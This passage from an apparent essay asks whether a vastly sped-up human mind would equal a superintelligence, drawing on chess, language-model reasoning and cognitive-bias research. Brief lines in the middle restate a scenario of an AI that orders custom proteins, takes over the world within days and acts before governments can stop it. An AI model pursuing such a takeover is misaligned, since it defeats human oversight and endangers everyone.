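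The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists worked out what the system was for in 2005 by matching pieces of it to virus DNA in genetic databases. Those databases had been tiny in the 1980s, so a fast thinker in 1987 would have had to wait for much of the evidence.

Amodei is more convincing about clinical trials. He argues that many trials are slow because most drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to tell a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked ten times better would need about a hundredth as many. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months. But a drug against ageing would still need years of observation, unless researchers found an early sign that it was working.

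Amodei's forecast gives little support to the idea that speed alone is enough. Speed alone could make biology ten times faster only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of research time now, which is hard to believe when a single animal experiment can take months. Most of the tenfold gain he forecasts would have to come from running more experiments at once and choosing them better. A single ordinary biologist thinking 1,000 times faster would have plenty of time to choose well, but might lack the judgement of the prizewinners in Amodei's forecast, and couldn't run more experiments without more laboratories.

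Amodei has since made bolder forecasts. Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that in September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. This is the sort of technique that Amodei thinks drives biology. Amodei responded that curing most diseases in five to ten years was possible if AI could help at every stage of biomedical research, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). The condition matters because, by Amdahl's law, a single slow stage could limit the whole process.

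In a November video promoting Anthropic's share sale to investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years. Amodei was more careful in his 2024 essay. There he counted five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, and expected that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse. His claim in the video counts from the present and includes neither exception.

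Slow institutions delay responses to danger as well as cures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) warns that AI could go from a toy to his imagined population of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. A fast mind might have to wait for people when it needed their help, but not when it was trying to act before they could stop it.

### Fields that wait and fields that don't

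In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky accepted that some fields depend on instruments more than on thinking. Particle physicists need accelerators, which are expensive and slow to build. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might just be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematics is at the other extreme, because mathematicians need almost nothing except thought. AI research is in between, since its experiments run on computers. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has already sped up this research sharply.

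Yudkowsky asks whether mathematics has advanced at about the same pace as everything else people do, or much faster. If waiting were badly holding back other fields but not mathematics, mathematics should have pulled well ahead. The test is clever but hard to carry out, because nobody has a common measure for comparing a proof with a vaccine.

Even in biology, some of the slow work is thinking. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) asks which tasks AI systems like today's would speed up tenfold or a hundredfold. TsviBT suggests that they would only slightly speed up the design of new kinds of experiment and the conceptual understanding of biology. If so, better thinking would help biology a great deal, but a faster version of today's AI might not provide it.

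Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night. This shows that their equipment isn't scarce, but researchers could still be waiting for experiments to finish. Cells keep growing in an incubator overnight, and a biologist who never slept would still have to wait for them.

His argument about money is stronger. Nobody can buy faster brains for researchers, so there has been little reason to build much faster instruments. If thinking became fast and cheap, a sensible investor would spend money on speeding up whatever was then the slowest part of research, for example by buying robots that prepare samples or machines that run many tests at once. Today's waits may therefore be much longer than necessary, and the way research time is now split between thinking and waiting is a poor guide to the speedup that Amdahl's law would allow later.

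He also gives the main objection to this argument, that building new instruments takes far longer than writing new software. He compares this delay to one in the first nuclear reactor, where about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, after the fragments of split atoms had broken down further. The reaction couldn't keep growing without these late neutrons. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, but it would have doubled every tenth of a second if every neutron had come out at once. Similarly, a small amount of slow construction could limit how quickly a very fast mind makes progress.

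Yudkowsky thinks such a mind would get past this stage quickly. He suggests picturing a civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, extracting all it can from existing data and looking for the quickest way to get better tools. In the thirteenth century even a superintelligence might have needed a long time to build advanced tools, but today it could order custom proteins from a laboratory. He imagines an AI that takes over the world in four days but experiences 20,000 years of waiting for its proteins to arrive. Gwern points out that an emulation with nothing to do could slow itself to ordinary speed and experience the wait as only four days. Either way, a government that needed weeks to respond would be too late.

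## Does more thinking time produce better answers?

A mind that waited 20,000 subjective years for a parcel of proteins could spend that time improving its plan. If plans keep improving for as long as someone works on them, a mind of ordinary ability can make up for its lack of talent by working longer, but if they stop improving after a month, the remaining years don't make the plan any better.

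### Unlimited time on hard puzzles

The test that Finney suggested to Bostrom would give an average person unlimited time on hard Mensa problems. Psychologists' distinction between speed tests and power tests makes the idea more precise. In a pure speed test, every question is easy enough that anyone would eventually get it right, and the score is how many they finish in the time allowed. In a pure power test, the questions get steadily harder and there is no time limit, so the score depends on how hard a question people can solve. Most intelligence tests mix the two.

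A person whose mind ran at 1,000× speed would get a perfect score on any pure speed test, but their score on a pure power test wouldn't change, because they already had all the time they wanted. Finney was in effect guessing that discovering relativity is like a power test.

In 2004, Brent Bridgeman and two colleagues reported an experiment that gave students more time per question on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They removed questions from a 30-minute section, so that some students had about 78 seconds for each verbal question instead of 51. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800. A similar change raised maths scores by less than 30 points, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The strongest students tended to gain most, and students who scored 400 or below gained nothing.

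This fits Finney's guess, since extra time didn't help the students who found the questions hardest. But they got only 50% more time, which is far from unlimited. The Mega Test, published in *Omni* magazine in 1985, was closer to his test. It had 48 very hard puzzles and no time limit, and it allowed reference books. Thousands of readers sent in answers, and very few solved nearly all of the puzzles. Nobody knows how long each reader tried before giving up, so the result may reflect patience as much as ability. Finney was also right to worry about cheating, because answers later spread online.

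Second thoughts help people somewhat. Justin Kruger and colleagues examined the eraser marks on 1,561 psychology exam papers in 2005. About half of the changed answers went from wrong to right, and a quarter went from right to wrong.

None of these tests gave anyone time to learn. A sped-up person could study mathematics for ten subjective years before looking at the first question, which might help far more than thinking about the question for ten years. The tests are therefore better evidence about the effect of thinking longer with existing knowledge than about everything a fast mind could do.

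### Chess players with more time

Chess gives better measurements because every game has a result and strong programs can grade every move. Ratings put players on a single scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent. A keen club player might be rated 1,500, a new grandmaster 2,500 and the world's best player about 2,850.

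Some tournaments on the chess website Lichess let players halve their clock before a game. *Fair time handicaps* uses tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player did so. Halving the clock lowered that player's performance by 293 rating points in one-minute games, 168 in three-minute games and 155 in five-minute games. The true effect of having less time could be smaller, because players may choose to halve their clock when they care less about the result.

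The author then used the figures to set handicaps for a tournament among five friends. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger player started with about one minute and the weaker player with four, to offset a rating gap of about 250 points. The stronger players scored 10½ points out of 20. Twenty games are weak evidence, but more time apparently made up for less skill.

Professionals' play suffers less when they have to hurry. Regan (2018), in *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws*, rated chess players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. At about a quarter of the standard thinking time, top players performed 200 to 210 rating points worse on average, or about 100 points for each halving. But world champion Magnus Carlsen played better in the fast games that decided his 2018 title match than in the slow ones, with a rating of about 2,945, though the margin of error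 was 190 points. Regan accepts that an opponent's collapse can inflate the winner's rating.

Comparing quick and slow moves within the same games is misleading. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) finds that, among more than 80,000 moves by chess professionals, the faster ones were better on average. This is probably because players move quickly when the right move is obvious and think for a long time when they are stuck, not because thinking made the slow moves worse. Among moves that took equally long, quality was lower when the player was under more time pressure or the position was more complex.

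These figures allow a rough version of Finney's test. A thousand-fold speed-up is about ten doublings. If each doubling added 100 points, a club player rated 1,500 would play at 2,500, the level of a new grandmaster. Matching the world's best would take a speed-up of about 12,000×. If instead the first doubling added 100 points and each later one added 10 per cent less than the one before, the player would reach only about 2,150 at 1,000×, and no speed-up would take them past 2,500.

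The gains seem to shrink at about that rate between five-minute games and tournament games, though the two figures come from different players and methods. Nobody has measured what happens beyond normal tournament time. On this evidence, an ordinary player with a thousand times as long to think would become very good, but probably wouldn't become the best in the world without also using the time to study.

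### Chess programs with more time

Chess programs allow a much wider range of thinking times. When the 2013 program Houdini 3 examined 2,000 positions a move, its rating was roughly 1,280, which is beginner level. At about four million positions a move, its rating was about 3,200, far above any human. That increase took eleven doublings in positions examined, with the first adding 303 points and the last adding 79.

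This seems to strongly support the view that speed is enough, since the same program went from beginner to superhuman with more thinking time alone. Ratings based on games between copies of one program tend to exaggerate the gains, but even half the rise would be enormous. The result applies less directly to people, because Houdini has two advantages that a sped-up human beginner would lack. It searches millions of positions without forgetting one or getting bored, and its rules for judging a position came from programmers who knew a lot about chess.

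*Time odds matches* gives similar results for eleven programs, each of which played a copy of itself that had twice as much time. These are four of the programs, from weakest to strongest.

| Program | Approximate rating | Gain from 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Draws in the 8-to-16-second match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |
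| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 53% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |

The chess program Fruit gains over 100 points from each doubling of thinking time, and its gains show little sign of shrinking. Stockfish 14 gains much less, but it was already so good that nine in ten games against a slower copy of itself ended in a draw. In a 2026 forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass says the gain is almost zero for today's top programs, compared with about 70 points in the past, but gives no data.

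Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. If they are right, a nearly perfect player has little to gain from more thought, however useful it would be in a harder game. There is good evidence that draws hide real differences in skill. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements on the chess program Stockfish, reports matches between version 17 and the older version 14. In one-minute games from ordinary openings, version 17 led by 72 rating points. From lopsided positions, which are harder to draw, it led by 164.

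The levelling-off at the top of computer chess therefore isn't a good reason to expect the same in science, where nobody has come close to the equivalent of perfect play. The steady shrinking of Houdini's gains is a better reason, because much of it happened at levels of play where people still had plenty to learn about the game.

### Models that think for longer

Test-time compute is the computation an AI model uses to think about a question before it answers. Researchers can give the same model the same question with different amounts of time, which makes for a cleaner experiment than anyone could run on people.

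In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. On a hard American mathematics exam for secondary-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose fairly steadily each time its thinking time doubled. As in chess, each further gain of a few points takes another doubling of computation.

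Later research found questions that models answer less accurately when they think for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right when it thought briefly, but 85 to 90 per cent when it thought for longer. In the worst case, with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent to 30 per cent. In their written reasoning, the models often reached the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

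DeepSeek R1's score fell with length in a comparison that sorted five answers to each question from shortest to longest. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between quick and slow chess moves. When Gema and colleagues instead told DeepSeek R1 how long to think, its score no longer fell. Claude Opus 4 still did worse with more time, so the extra thinking probably did cause its errors.

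On logic puzzles, several models did better when told to think longer, but when they weren't told how long to think, most models' longest answers were less accurate than their shortest. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models thought. When models predicted students' grades, longer thinking led them to rely on misleading clues, but giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

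Training can change whether more thinking time helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Before it was trained to reason, its accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After standard training, which rewards correct answers, longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. When training also rewarded good reasoning, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Another version, also penalised for unnecessary reasoning, reached 77.1 per cent with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or a couple of sentences.

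Even the successful version performed best at a certain length of thinking. People may be similar, since a good researcher learns when to stop, check or start again, and someone without those habits could waste a very long time.

In 2024, METR compared AI models with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks. With two hours for each task, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided into separate attempts, they scored twice as high as the AI systems. Those models are long out of date, so we can't use these results to infer when people would catch up with today's models. The results still show that comparing minds at a single time limit can be misleading. The models looked far more capable than the experts at two hours, but they gained much less from having sixteen times as long.

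### One mind for longer, or many minds at once

Kasparov's 1999 chess victory over the World team looks like a win for one mind with plenty of time over thousands of minds working at once. He had about twelve hours for each move, compared with about three minutes in a tournament, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky estimates that a typical vote by the team involved several thousand times as many brain connections as Kasparov had. He blames the team's defeat partly on the fact that members could describe their analysis to one another but couldn't copy it directly between brains.

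The team did best when it worked most like a single mind. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of its four official advisers, collected everyone's suggestions into one large tree of possible moves. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50, and the position was still a draw after that. The team made its losing mistake on move 54, when the voters followed Krush instead of another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, whose recommended move would have held the draw.

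Kasparov also read the team's public discussion during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts. Yudkowsky added a note saying this weakens the evidence substantially. Kasparov was partly using the crowd's thinking, and it's hard to say how he would have done without it.

Chess programs divide their work much more efficiently. According to *Useful data*, giving Stockfish eight processors instead of one added 179 points in one-minute games, while giving a single processor eight times as long added 218. With 64 processors, the program needed about twice as much total work to play equally well, so using them helped roughly as much as giving one processor 32 times as long. The processors share a table of positions already examined, which is close to the direct copying that Kasparov's opponents lacked. If copies of an emulation could share thoughts this easily, running more copies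 would provide much of the benefit of running one faster.

Copies that can't share their thoughts can still vote, but voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If each of 101 copies has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each copy's chance is 40 per cent, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

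Choosing well among the answers can help more than voting. On the same mathematics exam, o1 scored 74 per cent with one attempt, 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a separate scoring program picked from 1,000. Extra attempts use a lot of computation for the accuracy they add, though. In December 2024, OpenAI's next model, o3, went from 76 to 88 per cent on a set of visual puzzles when it used 172 times as much computation, mostly on more attempts. Separate attempts also don't shorten a chain of steps that depend on one another.

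### How much speed is better thinking worth?

We can sometimes calculate how much faster a less able thinker would have to run to keep up with a better one. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the simplest case. If a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long. Running that programmer at four times the speed would make up the difference.

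Large projects have plans within plans, so the losses multiply. If a weak planner doubles the work at each of ten levels, the project takes 1,024 times as long. A thousand-fold speed-up would roughly offset ten such levels, and a million-fold speed-up about twenty. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly small difference in ability at each level could offset a very large advantage in speed.

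*Intermediate Superintelligence* also uses a well-known puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour. You can find how far the fly goes by adding up its trips, which are 12 miles, then 2.4, then 0.48 and so on for ever, but it is quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

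In a popular story, someone puts the puzzle to von Neumann, who answers at once. When the questioner says he must know the trick, von Neumann replies, "What trick?" He had added up the series. If the story is true, he used the long method so quickly that he seemed to have used the short one. But he already knew how to sum an infinite series, and someone who didn't might never work out how.

Chess programs show that the extra speed needed to make up for lower quality may not be a fixed multiple. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, but about 16 times as long in one-minute games. The ratio of positions searched rises even faster. To search 20 half-moves deep from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examines about seven times as many positions as Stockfish 17, rising to about 21 times as many at 30 half-moves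 and about 338 times at 49. The newer program skips more lines of play, so equal depth doesn't mean equal strength. Still, the gap widens as the problem grows, as it did with the list of names.

A method can also stop before it reaches a good answer. Suppose a program that plans delivery routes always settles on one 20 per cent longer than the best. Running it faster produces the same bad route sooner. If the program makes some random choices, repeated runs may find a better route, and speed then improves the result. But if it can never produce the best route, no speed-up will make it equal to a program that can.

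People who lack the insight to solve a problem can in principle still solve it by trying every possible answer, provided they can recognise a right one. A mathematician with no ideas at all could write out every possible string of symbols and check whether it was a proof. For a proof only 100 characters long, written with 30 different symbols, there are about 5 × 10^147 strings. Checking one each subjective second at a million times ordinary speed would take more than 10^134 calendar years. The speed needed to make up for a lack of insight in this way is far too high to be practical, and no speed is enough if the person can't recognise the answer.

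A very small chance of making a discovery is hard to distinguish from no chance at all. At a million times ordinary speed, a mind would live through 25,000 forty-year careers in a calendar year. If an average person had one chance in 10,000 per career of discovering general relativity, such a mind could expect to find it within about five months. At one chance in a billion, it would take 40,000 calendar years, and Finney's test couldn't distinguish that from no chance. The calculation also treats every career as an independent attempt, though one person might have the same blind spots in all of them.

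## Which human limits would survive a speed-up?

A person sped up enough to live through 25,000 careers in one calendar year would have the same brain in all of them. The speed-up would remove the limits that only make people slow. Writing, software and extra copies of the person could make up for some of the others. The limits that remained would be the difference between a fast human and a better mind.

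### Holding things in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can usually repeat back about seven digits or words after hearing them once. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that working memory holds only about four items, and that people reach seven by rehearsing silently or grouping items. Grouping works because a familiar group counts as one item. The string FBICIANASA is hard to remember as ten letters but easy as FBI, CIA and NASA.

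Practice lets people form bigger groups. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and two colleagues described a student who practised remembering digits for more than 230 hours and increased the number he could recall from seven to 79. He was a runner, and he turned strings of digits into running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six. He had learned to form bigger groups of digits, but his working memory was no larger.

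Someone running at 1,000× speed could fit those 230 hours into 14 minutes, then do the same in one field after another. That would largely compensate for a small working memory in fields where people already know which facts to group together. It would help less in new research, where nobody knows the useful groupings yet.

Writing makes up for limited storage, which is why people can do long multiplication on paper but not in their heads. But to notice that two notes contradict each other, a person has to think of both at once. Suppose someone has 1,000 pages of notes and spends a minute on each combination of pages. There are about 500,000 pairs, which would take nearly a year without sleep, or about eight hours at 1,000× speed. The 166 million sets of three would take 115 days at that speed, and the 41 billion sets of four would take 79 years. So speed and paper can replace a bigger working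 memory when an idea joins two or three facts, but for ideas that join more, the person needs some way of guessing which pages to compare.

Software can search the notes, but it wouldn't speed up along with the mind, so the faster the mind runs, the less its software helps. At 1,000 times ordinary speed, a processor that runs three billion cycles a second completes only three million per subjective second, about as many as a home computer of 1981. At a million times, it completes 3,000, while ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, could do 5,000 additions a second in 1945. These comparisons are rough, because modern processors do far more per cycle and many of them can share a search.

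### Ten bits a second

People also take in and give out information slowly. A good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per character, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister find that people take in information at similar rates in very different activities. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. A champion who studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 12 bits a second. Their figures range from about 5 bits a second for simple laboratory choices to 30–50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second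 is only a typical value.

It is also a narrow measure because it counts only the choices that change the outcome of a task, as Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. It doesn't count how hard someone presses a key or the fine finger control needed to turn a cube. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025). Rates can also be lower. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimate that cognitive control, which selects what a person attends to, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second.

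A speed-up would completely remove this slowness as measured by outside clocks. At 1,000×, a good typist could write a novel as long as *War and Peace* in about five minutes, if the typist already knew what to write and the keyboard could keep up.

Brain implants probably can't do the same. Elon Musk hopes they will let people communicate with computers much faster than their fingers allow, but Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still send about 10 bits a second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could overcome the limit. An emulation overcomes it by running the whole brain faster. It would probably need a simulated body running equally fast, because brains seem tuned to the timing of bodies. Jiang notes that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold during evolution while their rhythms hardly changed, possibly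 because muscles work at much the same pace in all mammals.

A sped-up human mind would still learn no faster by its own clock. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who learned 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than four gigabytes. Today's language models learn from trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 76,000 subjective years to read ten trillion words, or 76 calendar years at 1,000×. A sped-up person would need far less reading than a language model to become competent in a subject, but would still be much less widely read.

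Running out of room for memories is a more distant problem. Zheng and Meister estimate from the number of connections in a brain that it can store no more than about 50 terabytes. Filling that at 10 bits a second would take about 1.6 million subjective years, which is 1,600 calendar years at 1,000× speed but only 19 months at 1,000,000×. They consider the capacity figure a vast overestimate, but people forget most of what they learn long before they run out of space. Notes help with forgetting if the person remembers that they exist.

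People can also follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A speed-up largely removes this limit, since a grandmaster at 1,000× could work through a thousand lines of play in the time an ordinary one takes for one. A thousand ordinary copies could also take one line each. Either way, someone would then have to compare the results while able to hold only about four of them in mind at once.

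### Three errors that people make

More room and speed don't help someone who reasons badly. Psychologists have documented dozens of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a stated standard of good reasoning.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65.

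The conjunction error is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a politically active former philosophy student, to a group of people, and about 85 per cent of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the card task in the 1960s. In one version, four cards lie on a table, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. They show 3, 8, green and brown. A friend says that every card with an even number is green on the back. Which cards should you turn over to find out whether the friend is lying?

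The answer is the 8 and the brown card, but many people choose the 8 and the green card. A brown back on the 8 would break the rule, and so would an even number on the other side of the brown card. The green card can't help, because the friend never said that odd-numbered cards weren't green.

### Shortcuts for a slow brain?

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that many biases come from making good use of limited time and mental effort. On this view, people who anchor start from a number already in mind, adjust it in small steps and stop when another step isn't worth the effort. Suppose the first number is 40 too low and each step removes a tenth of the remaining error. The error is about 14 after ten steps and about 0.2 after 50. In the model Lieder (2020) describes, enough adjustments lead to the best estimate the person's knowledge allows. If people do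 think this way, a mind with 1,000 times as long to think could almost stop anchoring.

The rival explanation is that many errors come from how people represent a problem, or from their wish to defend what they already believe. Someone who thinks the card task is about finding even numbers and green backs may never consider what would break the rule, and would then spend any extra time on the wrong cards.

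Even if Lieder and Griffiths are right, speed wouldn't remove every bias. They count processing speed as only one constraint on the mind, along with working memory and the basic operations it can perform. They also think most of people's shortcuts come from evolution, childhood and experience, so a newly sped-up person would start with habits that suited a slow brain. An hour of careful thought would also feel as long and tedious to them as to anyone else, so they might not bother.

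### Do time and money help?

The best evidence for the shortcut view comes from *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018), which asked people to predict when a passenger's bus would leave and varied whether they lost points for slow answers and for wrong ones. People moved about 20 per cent of the way from their starting guess to the actual time when they lost points only for slowness, and 58 per cent when they lost points only for errors. So people adjust more when mistakes are penalised and taking time is not.

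They still fell well short, though part of the gap isn't bias, because the buses were late by random amounts and even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have varied less than the actual times. The experiment was also small, with 24 people in the analysis.

A much larger experiment gave a less encouraging result. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could win an ordinary bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others could win 100 times as much, more than most of them earned in a month.

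The tasks included trick questions. In one, a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, though the tempting answer is 10. In another problem, about cancer screening, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has only about an 8 per cent chance of having cancer, but most people guess much higher.

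| Task | Extra time per question with the large bonus | Correct with the ordinary bonus | Correct with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 56 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Screening and a similar problem, in percentages | 142 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| The same problems, in whole numbers | 191 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Card task with numbers and colours | 52 seconds | 19% | 14% |
| Card task about under-age drinkers | 29 seconds | 59% | 62% |

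Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically clear. Anchoring didn't change, and raising the anchor by ten points still raised people's answers by about five. Enke and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against the shortcut explanation of anchoring.

I would be a mistake to treat this as a test of unlimited time, however.

The large bonus made people think for only about 70 seconds longer on average, and nobody used all of the 100 minutes available. Each extra minute was associated with about one percentage point more accuracy. If the extra time caused that gain and the gain continued at the same rate, everybody would solve the card task within an hour and a half, or about five seconds at 1,000× speed. But people who take longer differ from others in many ways, and the gain probably stops once someone has settled on the wrong way of looking at the problem.

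The students also rated their confidence on the card tasks at 6.2 out of 7 on average, although only 14 per cent of answers to the version with numbers and colours were right. People who think they have solved a problem have no reason to keep working on it, even if a speed-up gives them another century to do so.

In 2020, Asher Lawson, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll compared hurried and unhurried thinking in 1,706 people, using problems that included tests of the conjunction error. Hurrying people clearly made their answers worse, but slowing them down helped only a little, if at all. People did better when they also knew the rule that a problem required. This suggests that a speed-up would protect a mind from the mistakes people make when hurried, but would do much less about the mistakes they make when they have plenty of time. That protection could still matter a great deal in a fast-moving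 contest with ordinary people.

Other evidence on anchoring is mixed. If anchoring comes from a shortage of mental effort, groggy people should anchor more. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that people woken at night did not, though an earlier experiment found more anchoring in people whose mental resources were depleted. In another study, workers had between 10 and 25 seconds to respond to an AI's wrong prediction, and those with the most time departed from it more often. Collins is sceptical of that result in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, noting that the researchers reported only one statistical test of the pattern and that their chart may contain an error.

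### Training and argument

The two versions of the card task have the same logic. When the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 18, most people know to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Changing the story helped far more than offering a month's income. A person who learned to translate abstract problems into familiar ones could therefore avoid many errors, and a fast mind would have plenty of time to learn.

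Training reduces biases to some extent. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game that showed players their own biases and let them practise avoiding them. It reduced six biases, including anchoring, by roughly a third or more immediately afterwards and by about a quarter two or three months later. In a later study, business students who had taken similar training were less likely to choose a bad option in a case that their teachers presented as ordinary coursework. A subjective month of training would take 43 minutes at 1,000×, but it would only cover biases that somebody had already identified.

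Discussion may help even more. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9 per cent of students solved a version of the card task alone, compared with about 75 per cent of groups of five or six. Usually a group needs only one member who sees the answer and can explain it. Copies of one person would gain less because they share the same blind spots, unless they deliberately argued opposite sides or studied different subjects first.

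A footnote in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* connects this to a theory that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others, which would explain why people find flaws in others' ideas more easily than in their own. If the theory is right, a mind that thinks alone for a thousand years could become very good at defending its first opinion.

Dan Kahan and colleagues reported something like this in a study that asked about 1,100 Americans what a table of results implied. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better than others. When it was about gun control, they did well mainly if the right answer suited their politics. They were 45 percentage points more likely to get the gun control question right when the answer suited them, while the gap for people who were bad with numbers was 25 points.

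But when Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the study in 2021, they found little evidence that the distortion grew with numerical ability. In 2020 Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook had people judge news headlines first in a hurry and then at leisure. With more time, people believed fewer false headlines, including ones that suited their politics. So it isn't safe to assume that more thought makes people more partisan, though how people judge a headline after a few seconds is also poor evidence of how someone would treat a conviction they had defended for centuries.

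### Are the biases really mistakes?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that many supposed biases are sensible rules of thumb, or sensible readings of odd questions. For example, people asked what Linda "probably" is may take the word to mean "fits her description". When Klaus Fiedler instead asked in 1988 how many of 100 women like Linda would be bank tellers, and how many would be feminist bank tellers, the share of people who mistakenly ranked the second above the first fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten.

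Simple rules can also beat careful thought. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About 62 per cent of American students correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the German students, many of whom had never heard of San Antonio. The Germans picked the city they recognised, a rule the Americans couldn't use because they had heard of both.

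If Gigerenzer is right, a fast mind has fewer faults to correct than the long lists of biases suggest, and it might do worse if it replaced good rules with elaborate calculations. But his objection doesn't account for every fault. In the Nairobi experiment, putting the screening problems into whole numbers, as he recommends, raised correct answers from 11 to 26 per cent, so most answers were still wrong.

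Good rules of thumb also depend on feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites research showing that weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians become experts, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often don't. Weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether they were right, but an intelligence analyst may never find out. Tetlock's best forecasters of world events, who got regular feedback, cut their error score from 0.25 to 0.07 between the first and second years of his tournament, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

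Speed makes this sort of learning slower by the mind's own clock. At 1,000×, someone who predicts an election 300 days away waits more than 800 subjective years for the result. They could practise on past events whose outcomes they didn't know, and in mathematics they could get feedback as fast as they could check a proof. But their judgement of living people would improve only about as fast as those people acted.

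### How long could a mind last?

Daily tiredness would hardly be a problem. If an emulated brain still needed eight hours of sleep, it would get them in 29 seconds at 1,000×. Longer stretches are harder to predict. Vinge guessed that his million-fold prisoner would last a few weeks of outside time, which is far more subjective time than any human has lived. No one has lived for more than about 122 years, and a mind would pass that age in a little over an hour at a million times ordinary speed, or in about 45 days at 1,000×. Nobody has direct evidence about what happens to a human mind after that age.

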